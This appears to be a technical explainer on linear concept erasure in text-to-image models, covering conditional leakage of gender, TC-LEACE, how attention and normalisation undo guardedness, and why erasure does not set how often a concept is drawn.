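In the table of four prompts, the first number on its own is independent of gender. It is 1 for one of the two women and one of the two men, so even a nonlinear classifier can learn nothing about gender from it. But if we also know that the prompt is set on a beach, we can infer the gender from the same number with certainty.

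He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, meaning the information about Z that an embedding adds once we know another attribute, W. They distinguish it from imputation, which means guessing Z from W alone, as when the word "nurse" suggests a woman. In the medical data they had in mind, W is a diagnosis that the recipient of the embeddings is allowed to predict. In an image generator, W can be the profession or clothing that the user states in the prompt.

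A person's profession is a strong hint of gender in current image generators. According to *Negation without Confusion* (2026), the embedding of a prompt about a dentist already carries information about gender, spread over several correlated patterns. For *ContextBias* (2026), Kolli, Emami and colleagues generated 66,240 images of people in 92 professions with four models. Signs of gender and typical work clothes remained common even when the prompt put the person in a setting unrelated to the job. Three of the four models drew every dancer as a woman in every type of setting.

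Linear erasure runs into a conflict when W and Z are associated like this. Suppose half the prompts are about nurses and half about mechanics, and that 80 per cent of the nurses but 20 per cent of the mechanics are women. Each embedding has one number for gender and one for profession.

| Prompt | Share of prompts | Embedding | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| a woman working as a nurse | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.7) |
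| a man working as a nurse | 10% | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.3) |
| a woman working as a mechanic | 10% | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.3) |
| a man working as a mechanic | 40% | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.3) |

LEACE makes the gender number the same for everyone, but it must also change the profession number, which averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men because most of the women are nurses. LEACE subtracts 0.3 for women and adds 0.3 for men, so both averages become 0.5. No linear classifier can then predict gender better than a constant guess. But before the erasure, every nurse had a profession number of 1. Now female nurses have 0.7 and male nurses have 1.3, so a nurse's gender can be read from the profession number.

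### Why no linear eraser can avoid this

He and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable, using only group averages. Let π₁ be the share of women who are nurses and π₀ the share of men who are, here 0.8 and 0.2. Take any linear score of the erased embedding, and suppose that it guards gender within each profession, so that female and male nurses have the same average, g₁, and female and male mechanics have the same average, g₀. The average over all women is then

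(1 − π₁) g₀ + π₁ g₁

and the average over all men is the same expression with π₀ in place of π₁. Subtracting one from the other gives

women's average − men's average = (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀)

If the embedding also guards gender overall, the left side is zero. Because profession and gender are associated, π₁ − π₀ is not zero, so g₁ must equal g₀. The score then has the same average for nurses and mechanics. An eraser therefore can't simultaneously guard gender overall, guard it within each profession, and keep a linear signal of the profession.

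A related formula gives the size of what remains. The covariance between the erased embedding and Z within each profession, averaged over the professions, equals

−Cov(W, Z)(μ′₁ − μ′₀)

where μ′₁ and μ′₀ are the mean erased embeddings of nurses and mechanics. The leftover therefore grows with the strength of the association and with the amount of profession information that survives. In the example, Cov(W, Z) is 0.15 and the mean profession numbers after erasure are 0.82 and 0.18, so the covariance left in that number is −0.096.

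Choosing a different eraser doesn't help. SPLINCE is designed to keep the linear signal of the task, so it must leave conditional leakage. A perfect nonlinear eraser has the same problem, because an embedding that is fully independent of gender but still contains information about profession must reveal gender within at least one profession. Conditional leakage is also possible when W and Z are unrelated, as in the example with beaches and kitchens. For a binary concept, LEACE removes a single direction, which isn't enough if gender appears along different directions for nurses and mechanics.

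The conflict also damages the information people want to keep. Before erasure, any nurse's profession number was 1 higher than any mechanic's. Afterwards, a male nurse's number is 1.6 higher than a female mechanic's, but a female nurse's is only 0.4 higher than a male mechanic's, so the most common combinations become the hardest to tell apart.

### Tests on faces and chest X-rays

For the 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, He and colleagues gave an attacker the erased embedding of a photograph and the true value of W. The attacker was either logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. They measured its AUROC separately among photographs with each value of W and averaged the results. After LEACE, the average over all pairs was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on which of the four image models produced the embeddings. The attacker retained between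 91.5 and 97.3 per cent of its original advantage over chance.

Most of this isn't due to the conflict between the two kinds of guardedness. The neural network did just as well without being told W, and most of the pairs are only weakly associated, so the network must mainly have used differences that the class means don't capture. A linear attacker that knows W is a better test of the theorem. This attacker scored an average of 0.579 on embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

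The second test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. W was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and Z was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Of the images with a tube, 88 per cent showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11 per cent of those without. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts a tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

After LEACE, the embeddings still contained information about tubes beyond what the diagnosis provides. An attacker given both the embeddings and the diagnosis could detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. A linear attacker scored 0.606. An attacker that saw only the embeddings scored 0.804. Because this is lower than 0.886, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

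Some of that linear leakage comes from fitting the eraser on one set of patients and using it on others. To remove this effect, He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same embeddings they released, so its guarantee held exactly. A linear attacker given the diagnosis still scored 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. The leakage the theorem predicts therefore occurs, but here it is much smaller than the nonlinear leakage.

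Another erasure method made the tube easier to detect within diagnoses. It subtracts from each embedding the average difference between images with and without a tube. The neural network's AUROC within diagnoses rose from 0.877 on the original embeddings to 0.944 after erasure. As in the example of the nurses, correcting for the overall difference introduced a new difference within each group.

Measurements of finished pictures can miss gender in a similar way. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) compared Sora's videos of doctors with its videos of men and of women, and found them almost equally similar to both (a difference of −0.04 standard deviations). When the researchers instead compared them with videos of male doctors and female doctors, the difference rose to more than 0.8, because work clothing had been hiding the association in the first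 comparison.

*Strike a POSE* (2026) compared pairs of images whose prompts differed only in asking for a man or a woman. Men and women differed in activity and in how they held their heads when the prompt named an occupation, but not in plain portraits. In one pair of chefs, only the man was working. Bare shoulders differed between men and women in portraits, but not when they wore work clothes. These results show that the visual signs of gender depend on the rest of the prompt, and that a single average over all prompts can miss them. They don't measure leakage after LEACE, because these generators had no eraser.

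### Erasing the concept within each group

In response, He and colleagues propose giving up overall guardedness. Their method, Task-Conditional LEACE or TC-LEACE, computes the covariance between the embedding and Z separately for each value of W, giving two vectors, c₀ and c₁. The eraser uses the LEACE formula, except that Q projects onto the space spanned by Σ^(−1/2)c₀ and Σ^(−1/2)c₁, so it removes at most two directions. Fitting the eraser requires labels for both W and Z, but it then works on any embedding without them. On the data used for fitting, it guarantees that no linear classifier can detect Z among examples with the same W.

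In the example above, TC-LEACE turns every nurse into (0.8, 1) and every mechanic into (0.2, 0). Women and men in the same profession now have identical embeddings. The second number still gives the profession, but the first, which used to give gender, is now the share of women in that profession. A linear classifier can therefore still guess that a nurse is probably a woman.

On the chest X-rays, TC-LEACE preserved much more useful information than LEACE. A linear probe for pneumothorax had an AUROC of 0.907 on the original embeddings, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. When the researchers fitted TC-LEACE on the released embeddings, linear attackers that knew the diagnosis scored at chance (0.502 and 0.483). But in the main test, the stronger attacker still scored 0.767, almost the same as after LEACE. On the faces, TC-LEACE helped mainly where the attributes were strongly associated,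 and over all 85 pairs its advantage in preserving information was not significant in the planned test.

TC-LEACE keeps the association between profession and gender by design, so it is the wrong tool for stopping the word "nurse" from producing pictures of women. It is better suited to hiding what a description reveals about a person's gender beyond what their profession suggests.

### Information that a network doesn't use

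Nearly all of these attackers are classifiers trained to find the concept. Image generators are not trained to do that, so they may never use the information that remains.

There is good evidence that networks can carry information without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a network's internal numbers can include leftovers from earlier processing that later steps never access. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes work in which probes recovered the correct answer from inside a language model that had given a wrong one. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested whether the properties a probe can read are the ones a language model uses, by erasing properties with INLP and measuring how the model's behaviour changed. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the property mattered to the task, according to *Response-Relevant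 Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). *LEACE* points out a similar mismatch in BERT, where linear probes detect part of speech best in the earlier layers, but erasing it did the most harm in layer 11.

However, a network can learn to use the remaining information even when it isn't trained to predict the concept. In its test on biographies, *LEACE* also measured how much the classifier's success rate in recognising each profession differed between women and men. The typical gap was 0.198 before erasure and 0.084 after it. Refitting the classifier on the erased embeddings raised the gap again to 0.158, although it was trained only to predict professions.

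A frozen denoiser can't adapt in this way, which favours erasure. But it learned to process prompts nonlinearly before anyone edited them, so it may already depend on some of the features that a linear eraser leaves in place.

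## How far into the generator does the guarantee reach?

Suppose an eraser has worked perfectly on a prompt's token embeddings, so that at every position, prompts with and without the concept have the same mean embedding. The denoiser in the early versions of Stable Diffusion first multiplies these embeddings by fixed matrices, which preserves the guarantee, but the softmax it applies next may not preserve it.

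### Keys and values stay guarded

The key for token i is W_K cᵢ, and its covariance with the concept is

Cov(W_K cᵢ, Z) = W_K Cov(cᵢ, Z) = 0

The same step with W_V covers the values. *LEACE* uses this step to work out which erasers are valid, and here the denoiser's matrix takes the eraser's place. Because zero covariance is equivalent to linear guardedness, no linear classifier can detect the concept in any single key or value. On new prompts, a small covariance usually remains, and the matrix carries it into the keys and values and may enlarge it.

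The proof needs equal means at each token position, and fitting one eraser to all the tokens pooled together doesn't ensure this. Afterwards, one coordinate of the embedding could average 1 for women and −1 for men at the first position, and the reverse at the second. The pooled averages are equal, so the pool is guarded, but a linear layer that gives most of its weight to the first position still recovers gender.

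The concept also has to be erased from both the keys and the values. Some methods, including that of Saha and colleagues, edit only the values, so the keys can still carry the concept and influence how much weight each token receives.

In the first cross-attention layer at the first denoising step, the query depends only on random noise, so for any given query, the attention score q·kᵢ is also a linear function of the embedding and has the same average in both classes. In later layers, the query depends on the prompt too, because earlier layers have mixed information from the prompt into the image. Even if the query and the key each have the same average in both classes, their dot product may not, because both now vary with the prompt.

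In some newer models the guarantee ends sooner. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructs the design of FLUX.1, a 2024 generator from Black Forest Labs, from its source code. A linear layer first converts each text embedding to 3,072 numbers, which preserves the guarantee. But the guarantee ends when the model applies adaptive layer normalisation, before it computes keys and values. This step subtracts the average of a token's own numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the result by amounts that depend partly on the pooled embedding of the prompt.

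The division in normalisation can by itself bring a concept back. For example, suppose four women have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four men have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average 0, so the values are guarded. If each embedding consists of one of these values and its negative, such as (−3, 3), normalisation turns every embedding into (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The first number then averages 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, so a linear classifier can use it to help tell them apart.

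### Two harmless tokens and one attention layer

A cross-attention layer outputs the sum of the terms aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the softmax weight on token i and vᵢ is its value. Within class z, each term has the average

E[aᵢvᵢ | z] = E[aᵢ | z] E[vᵢ | z] + Cov(aᵢ, vᵢ | z)

Linear guardedness makes only E[vᵢ | z] equal across the classes. The average weight can differ, because softmax exponentiates the scores, and scores with equal averages can have exponentials with different averages. The covariance between weight and value can differ too. Softmax also exposed gender in the four-label classifier from *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*.

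The earlier four-prompt example, in which gender depends on whether two numbers have the same sign, shows how this works if each number belongs to a separate token. Suppose each number is both its token's key and its value, and the query is 1.

| Prompt | Two tokens | Z | Plain average | Softmax weights | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a woman on a beach | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 |
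| a man on a beach | −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.76 |
| a woman in a kitchen | −1, −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.50, 0.50 | −1 |
| a man in a kitchen | 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.76 |

A plain average of the two tokens is linear, and its mean is 0 for both genders. Attention instead gives more weight to the larger token. This makes no difference for women, whose tokens are equal, but raises the output for men, whose tokens differ. The mean output is therefore 0 for women and 0.76 for men. A single attention layer makes gender detectable by a linear classifier, even though the layer was not trained to find it.

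In this example each token on its own is independent of gender, so even a perfect nonlinear eraser that works on one token at a time would have nothing to remove. The same can happen in ordinary language. If every marriage is between a man and a woman, "the queen's portrait" and "the king's spouse" describe women, while "the king's portrait" and "the queen's spouse" describe men. When all four phrases are equally common, neither the title nor the noun alone predicts the gender of the person described, but the two together determine it.

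### How large the leftover is

A formula for the leftover follows from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its value, slope and curvature there. Let g(h) be any smooth function of the erased embedding h, such as one number in the denoiser's noise estimate for a fixed noisy grid. If μ is the mean embedding that both classes share, then

g(h) ≈ g(μ) + ∇g·(h − μ) + ½ (h − μ)ᵀ H (h − μ)

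where ∇g is the vector of slopes at μ and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Now average over one class. The middle term vanishes because the class mean is μ. The last term becomes half the trace of HΣ_z, where Σ_z is the covariance matrix of class z and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term is the same for both classes, so

E[g | Z = 1] − E[g | Z = 0] ≈ ½ tr(H(Σ₁ − Σ₀))

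*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version of this expansion, which expresses a network's average loss as a sum of the data's central moments, each multiplied by a derivative. The comparison of two classes with equal means follows from it in a short derivation, but is not a result of the paper.

Suppose x is a single number with mean 0 in both classes and variances of 1.5 and 0.5, and let g(x) = x². The second derivative is 2, so the formula gives ½ × 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 1. This is exact, because the average of x² is 1.5 in one class and 0.5 in the other. For the attention layer in the table, the formula gives a difference of 1 between men and women, but the true difference is 0.76 because of higher-order terms.

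An eraser h′ = Ah + b changes the difference between the class covariances from Σ₁ − Σ₀ to A(Σ₁ − Σ₀)Aᵀ. Because LEACE removes so few directions, most of that difference can remain. Its effect on the denoiser's output depends on H. The effect will be tiny if the denoiser is almost linear over the range of embeddings that real prompts produce, or if it curves only in directions where the classes vary equally. The theorem does not bound the effect in any of these cases.

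Even if the covariances were equal, the third-order terms could still produce a difference. The approximation also assumes a smooth function. The ReLU is not smooth at zero, but Belrose and colleagues note that smooth functions can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

### What guidance and repetition do to it

Classifier-free guidance enlarges any average difference between the classes that remains at a given step. *Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that if the denoiser is locally linear in the condition, guidance shifts the sample in proportion to the difference between the noise estimates with and without the prompt. If the denoiser were linear across all prompts, H would be zero, and guidance would have no average difference to enlarge.

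Suppose a real denoiser's average noise estimates for the two classes differ by δ at some noisy grid. The estimate with an empty prompt is the same for both classes, so it cancels in the subtraction and the guided averages differ by sδ, where s is the guidance scale. According to Greenberg, one version of FLUX.1 learned to imitate guided outputs directly and takes the scale as an input, so this calculation doesn't apply to it.

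After the first step the calculation is no longer so clean. The images for the two classes have begun to diverge, so the estimates with an empty prompt differ too. Later steps can shrink this divergence or increase it. As a rough illustration, suppose that every step adds a small difference b and multiplies the existing one by r. After 50 steps the total is

b(r⁵⁰ − 1)/(r − 1)

which is about 18b for r = 0.95 and 209b for r = 1.05. Nobody can tell from the theorem about the embedding which case applies.

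A finished picture usually shows either a man or a woman, so a slight early tendency may be enough to decide between them. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) reports a similar effect in a very simple setting, where the data are single numbers clustered around −1 and 1 and a classifier supplies the guidance. The guidance pushed samples away from the classifier's decision boundary near 0, and larger guidance scales pushed them further. But that guidance was aimed at the class itself, whereas guidance towards "a doctor in a kitchen" need not push samples towards either gender.

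Early denoising steps probably matter most. Premkumar (2026) found in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* that, in models that generate pixels directly, the link between an image and its label forms mainly during these steps, while late steps fill in fine texture. Guidance strengthened the link, but the effect levelled off as guidance strength increased.

Premkumar explains that it is wrong to conclude from the guidance formula that the mutual information between prompt and image grows by a factor of (1 + w)², because the guided process doesn't reverse any known way of adding noise. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) likewise shows that guided samples don't follow the simple distribution that people often assume. So the s-fold increase at one step doesn't translate into a known increase in the finished pictures.

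The effect of a leftover trace of the concept also depends on where it arises. *HOSE* (2026) describes a test that injected identical random noise into cross-attention layers at various depths of a denoiser. Noise in the last four layers changed the final latent grid relatively little. Equally strong traces of a concept in two layers may therefore affect the picture very differently.

### Frozen and retrained denoisers

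A frozen denoiser can't adapt to erased embeddings, so it responds to the remaining concept information only as far as its existing nonlinear functions detect it. This is the best argument for expecting linear erasure to do more in practice than the theorem guarantees.

But trained networks usually depend on more than averages. Belrose and colleagues edited images of one class so that the distribution of each pixel value matched a second class, while largely preserving the relations between pixels. Between roughly 16 and 4,000 training steps, image classifiers tended to assign the edited images to the second class. With further training they stopped, because they had learned to use more complicated statistics. The experiment used classifiers rather than denoisers, but a finished denoiser has also trained well past the stage where simple statistics dominate.

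A frozen denoiser can also generate poor images when its inputs differ from those it was trained on. LEACE reduces this risk by making the smallest average change that removes linear information about the concept, but some edited embeddings may still be unlike the training inputs. If the concept then disappears from the images, the cause may be general damage to generation rather than the removal of information about the concept.

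Retraining removes the protection that freezing gave. Training adjusts a denoiser to minimise the squared error of its noise estimate, and the best possible estimate is the average of the true noise given the noisy image, the step and the embedding. If some nonlinear function of the erased embedding reveals whether the training picture shows a woman, using that function will generally improve the estimate. Training therefore pushes the denoiser towards using it, even though predicting gender is not part of the objective. Fine-tuning a generator with the eraser in place thus risks training it to undo the erasure.

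In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) tested how easily networks learn from such data. They applied LEACE directly to the pixels of three datasets of small labelled images and trained classifiers on the erased images. For every type of network and every dataset, learning was slower and the final loss was higher, but the networks still learned.

The researchers measured how hard learning was by the area under the learning curve, which plots loss on held-out images against training set size. With standardised pixels, this area rose from 7.14 to 8.49 for a simple feedforward network, but only from 5.09 to 5.20 for ConvNeXt V2, a modern image classifier. The second increase is about as large as the variation between training runs. These networks were trained to predict the erased label itself, so training rewarded them more for finding it than it would reward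 a denoiser.

### Erasing again at every layer

If nonlinear layers can bring a concept back, one response is to erase it after each of them. This is what concept scrubbing does in language models. The procedure in *LEACE* is:

1. Run the labelled data through the model as far as the first layer and fit a LEACE eraser to the activations there.
2. Apply the eraser, and pass the edited activations through the layer.
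3. Fit a new eraser to the activations that come out, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because every edit changes the activations that come after it. Erasers fitted separately to the unedited model and then switched on together may fail to remove the concept.

*LEACE* tested scrubbing on seven language models with between 160 million and 30 billion parameters, using part of speech as the concept and about four million tokens to fit the erasers. Scrubbing raised the prediction error of LLaMA 30B from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte. It raised that of Pythia 6.9B from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Erasing the same number of random directions hardly changed either model's error, so the loss of a few dimensions can't explain the damage.

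The models evidently relied on linearly encoded information about part of speech. This is encouraging for linear erasure, which would have done little harm to the performance of a model that relied on nonlinear features instead. But part of speech is a very broad concept, and *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower ones that measure whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

Even after scrubbing, the guarantee holds only where the erasers act. Activations that encode gender as the four prompts above do can pass unchanged through any number of erasers until some layer computes the product of the two numbers. The next eraser will remove the linear trace of that product, but the layer may already have used it, and the final output has no eraser after it unless someone adds one.

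*LEACE* also suggests scrubbing a model during training so that it learns to work without the concept. It leaves open whether the model would get around this by learning to encode the concept in a completely nonlinear way. Quirke and Belrose's classifiers make this seem likely, since they learned to use nonlinear information after a linear eraser was applied to their inputs. But they did not have an eraser at every layer, so they don't settle the question.

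No published work seems to have applied concept scrubbing with LEACE to an image denoiser. The erasers would be harder to fit than in a language model because a denoiser runs many times for each picture, and an edit at one step changes the noisy image that enters the next. The sequential fitting would have to run through the steps as well as the layers, so a denoiser with 16 erasers at each of 50 steps would need 800 fits. Sharing each eraser between steps would take fewer fits, but the class means would then be equal only on average over the steps, which is the same weakness that pooling the tokens has.

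Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) describe the most closely related method in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. It also adjusts activations layer by layer, fitting each layer after the previous ones have been edited. They applied it to the denoisers of SDXL and a fast version of FLUX.1. To suppress a concept such as a pink elephant, they compared activations for prompts with and without it. For each activation a, they fitted a map ωa + β that moves the distribution for prompts with the concept towards the distribution for prompts without it.

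This is steering rather than erasure, and it does not guarantee guardedness. If the same map acts on every prompt, it multiplies the difference between the class means by ω, though the actual method doesn't change activations outside the observed range, which complicates the calculation. A simpler version that only adds β leaves the difference unchanged because it shifts both classes equally. The method can therefore make elephants rarer while a linear classifier can still identify which prompts mentioned one.

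*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses the word "scrub", but for a different operation. It sets all of a layer's features to zero in the parts of the image where the concept seems to remain. But the zeros appear only where the method detects the concept, so their location can reveal that the prompt asked for it.

### What guarded pixels would mean

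Suppose the guarantee extended to the finished image, so that the pixels themselves linearly guarded the concept. By the same theorem, the average image with the concept would then equal the average image without it, but individual images could still contain the concept.

For example, suppose that half the pictures with the concept show a white figure on a black background, and the other half show the same figure in black on white. Their pixel-by-pixel average is a uniform grey. If every picture without the concept is that same grey, the two classes have the same average image, so the pixels linearly guard the concept even though anyone can see the figure in every picture that has it.

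Quirke and Belrose used LEACE to give all the classes the same average image, but the edited pictures remained easy to recognise, and one ship still looked like a ship. The detectors researchers use to measure draw rates are usually nonlinear networks, so they could also find the concept in every picture that shows it.

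## If the embedding says nothing about the concept, does the model stop drawing it?

Not necessarily, and a stronger eraser would not change that. Imagine one that makes the embeddings fully independent of the concept, so that no classifier of any kind can detect it. The picture depends on the embedding, the random seed and the denoiser's weights. The weights are the same for every prompt, and the seed has nothing to do with the prompt. The picture is therefore independent of Z too, which means that

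P(concept drawn | Z = 1) = P(concept drawn | Z = 0)

If the embedding carries no information about the concept, the model draws it exactly as often, on average, for prompts that ask for it as for prompts that don't. That rate could be zero, but it could also be 30 or 100 per cent.

### A thousand prompts

Suppose a model generates one image from each of 1,000 prompts, and users request a certain painter's style in half of them. Before erasure, the style appears in 58 per cent of the images for which it was requested and 2 per cent of the others, or 290 and 10 images. After perfect erasure, the request can't be inferred from the embedding, but the model could still draw the style 30 per cent of the time for every prompt. About 300 images would then still show the style, and about 150 of those would go to users who didn't request it, up from 10.

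The table adds two more invented generators. The last column gives the mutual information between the request and the concept event, which measures how much we can learn about whether the user asked for the style from whether it appears in the image.

| Generator | Draw rate if asked | Draw rate if not asked | Images with the style | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 58% | 2% | 300 | 0.32 bits |
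| Perfect erasure | 30% | 30% | 300 | 0 bits |
| Perfect erasure, other weights | 90% | 90% | 900 | 0 bits |
| Imperfect suppression | 2% | 0% | 10 | 0.01 bits |

The last generator is worse than the two above it by the standard of erasure, because all ten of its images reveal that the style was requested, but the painter would still prefer it.

Guardedness compares one group of prompts with another. It does not limit how often the concept appears overall, so two groups can match perfectly whether the concept appears in few of their images or many. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) draws a related distinction between the distribution of concepts for a single prompt and the distribution over all prompts, which depends on the prompts an auditor chooses.

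*LEACE* argues for erasure on the grounds that a model can use a concept only if its outputs carry information about it. This is correct if "using" a concept means responding to its presence in the input. But a generator that paints every picture in the same style, whatever style the prompt requests, doesn't use that style in this sense.

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) raised the same objection for language models in *Representation Surgery*. If we erase toxicity from a model's embeddings, the model may lose the ability to tell toxic text from harmless text, and it could then write toxic text more often. They didn't test that prediction. They concluded that most people who worry about toxicity want the model to write only harmless text, which erasure doesn't provide.

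### A low draw rate limits information, but not the reverse

Write E for the concept event and ρ for the draw rate. The information that the prompt carries about E is

I(prompt; E) = H(E) − H(E | prompt) ≤ H(E)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about E in bits. Entropy is never negative, which gives the inequality. For an event with probability ρ,

H(E) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.01 this is 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits, and it is smaller for lower rates. This is therefore the most information the prompt and the concept event can share when the draw rate is at most 1 per cent. Whether such a generator draws the concept is almost independent of the prompt, whatever its embeddings contain.

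Zero information doesn't limit the draw rate, because it requires only that H(E | prompt) equal H(E), which is possible for every ρ from 0 to 1. H(E) caps the information at the same 0.08 bits whether the generator draws the concept 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time.

A low average draw rate can also hide a few prompts that still produce the style. If 10 of the 1,000 prompts always produce it and the other 990 never do, the draw rate is 1 per cent and the information reaches its cap. Someone who knows one of those 10 prompts can get the style every time.

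### Which average should the embeddings move to?

Linear guardedness requires the two groups of prompts to have the same mean embedding, but it doesn't say what that mean should be. LEACE uses the overall mean. If a share p of the prompts used for fitting contain the concept, the overall mean is μ = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, so

μ − μ₀ = p(μ₁ − μ₀)

On average, prompts without the concept move a fraction p of the way towards the prompts with it. When the two groups are the same size, their averages meet halfway.

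In the invented embeddings below, the concept is a horse. The last column is the output of LEACE plus a constant, chosen so that the common mean is the cows' original mean.

| Prompt | Embedding | LEACE | LEACE, then subtract (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a horse in a field | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| a horse on a beach | (6, 3) | (4, 3) | (2, 3) |
| a cow in a field | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
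| a cow on a beach | (2, 3) | (4, 3) | (2, 3) |

Both edits guard the concept perfectly. After LEACE, the embedding of "a cow in a field" is halfway to that of "a horse in a field" and matches none of the original prompts, so it is unclear what the denoiser will draw from it. After the shift, every horse prompt has the embedding of the corresponding cow prompt, and the cow prompts have their original embeddings.

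LEACE makes the smallest edit that erases the concept, so it leaves out this shift. Its proof shows that moving the common mean by a vector c adds ‖c‖² to the mean squared change. Here the change rises from 4 to 8. An eraser meant to make embeddings indicate that the concept is absent has to make this larger change and needs a target, such as the mean of prompts without the concept.

The mix of prompts used for fitting also affects the target. If only 1 per cent of them mention horses, the overall mean lies just 1 per cent of the way from the mean of the other prompts to the mean of the horse prompts, so plain LEACE comes close to the target for absence. But the rarer the concept is in the sample, the more the class means tend to differ on new prompts.

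Singh and colleagues instead move only the embeddings that contain the concept, by μ₀ − μ₁. They prove that this is the smallest edit of its kind that makes the means equal. For the horses and cows, it gives the same result as the last column. But the method needs a rule for deciding which embeddings contain the concept. If the rule misclassifies an embedding, the method either fails to edit one that contains the concept or moves one that doesn't.

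They tested the idea on GPT-2, an early language model, by shifting its internal vectors whenever they were closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one. The share of prompts with a toxic completion fell from 25 to 16 per cent, and to 9 per cent when they also matched the covariances of the two groups.

### An image generator that passes the point of guardedness

For image generators, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, give LEACE an adjustable strength β, which multiplies the part that it subtracts. The covariance with the concept then becomes

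Cov(r(h), Z) = (1 − β) Cov(h, Z)

At β = 1 this is ordinary LEACE and the covariance is zero. At β = 2 the covariance has its original size but the opposite sign, so a linear classifier can predict the concept as easily as before. If guardedness caused the horses to disappear from the pictures, β = 1 should work best.

The researchers edited the outputs of every cross-attention layer in SDXL and used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched the word "horse". For prompts about horses, the score was 71.0 without an edit, 57.1 at β = 1 and 48.4 at β = 2. Ordinary pictures of motorcycles scored 51.8, so the pictures still matched "horse" better than motorcycles do at the guarded setting (β = 1), but worse at the unguarded one (β = 2). In a second set of results, apparently from the generator SANA, the corresponding scores were 72.1, 71.1 and 52.0, so ordinary LEACE (β = 1) made almost no difference.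 These scores measure average resemblance and can't be converted into draw rates, but they show that the concept can keep fading from the pictures while it becomes easier to read from the embedding.

Doubling the edit's strength does not reliably remove a concept either. When the researchers fitted the edit to switch horses and motorcycles, β = 2 swapped the two. The horse score for pictures from motorcycle prompts rose from 51.8 to 67.6, so horses apparently appeared in pictures meant to show motorcycles.

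MidSteer avoids the exchange by specifying a replacement. If Z₁ marks the unwanted concept and Z₂ the replacement, it finds the smallest affine edit for which

Cov(r(h), Z₁) = Cov(h, Z₂)

On the same prompts, the horse score was 51.2 for horse prompts and stayed at 51.9 for motorcycle prompts. When the task was to replace violence with peace, the violence score fell from 99.6 to 6.0 at the highest strength reported in the main comparison, compared with 28.2 for the exchange method at the same strength. If Z₂ is constant, meaning that no replacement concept is specified, its covariance is zero and MidSteer reduces to LEACE.

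### What the weights and the seed contribute

A prompt that doesn't mention a concept can still produce pictures of it. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (2023) gives the example of "a person", which produces pictures of both men and women. The model's weights determine how often each appears, and the seed determines which one appears in a given picture. Therefore, even moving an embedding to the mean for prompts without the concept keeps the concept out of the pictures only if the model rarely draws it from such prompts.

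An ideal denoiser retrained on perfectly erased embeddings would draw the concept as often as it appears in the training images that match what remains of the description. If 5 per cent of the training images described as paintings of a village are in the painter's style, then 5 per cent of the villages it paints will be too, whether or not the user names the painter. The rate is zero only if none of those training images have the style. Real denoisers don't reproduce these proportions exactly, and guidance changes them further. We can't calculate the rate this way for a frozen denoiser, because it was never trained on erased embeddings.

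An eraser that edits only the prompt embedding leaves the denoiser unchanged, so anyone with the model's files can turn the eraser off, just as they can turn off a filter on the finished pictures.

Audits suggest that models can often still draw a concept after an erasure method has changed their weights. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick et al., 2025) examined nine erasure methods and six concepts, including nudity and churches, in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For every method, it found seeds from which the edited model still drew the erased concept. The likelihoods of these seeds overlapped with those of seeds for unrelated pictures, but in the paper's example for nudity, both kinds were less likely than seeds normally sampled at random. The result therefore shows what the edited models can draw, but not how often they would draw it in ordinary use.

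Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, reached a similar conclusion about two widely used methods, Unified Concept Editing and Erased Stable Diffusion. They point out that erasure methods typically aim to stop a model from drawing the concept in response to a chosen set of prompts. Success on those prompts doesn't show that the method works on others, and they found that the edited models kept much of their ability to draw the concept.

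A larger audit had more mixed results. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on 13 concepts and had enough suppressed images to audit 67 of the 78 combinations. In 40 of those 67, a detector found the concept again often enough to meet their criterion. The 40 included 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles or copyrighted characters and logos.

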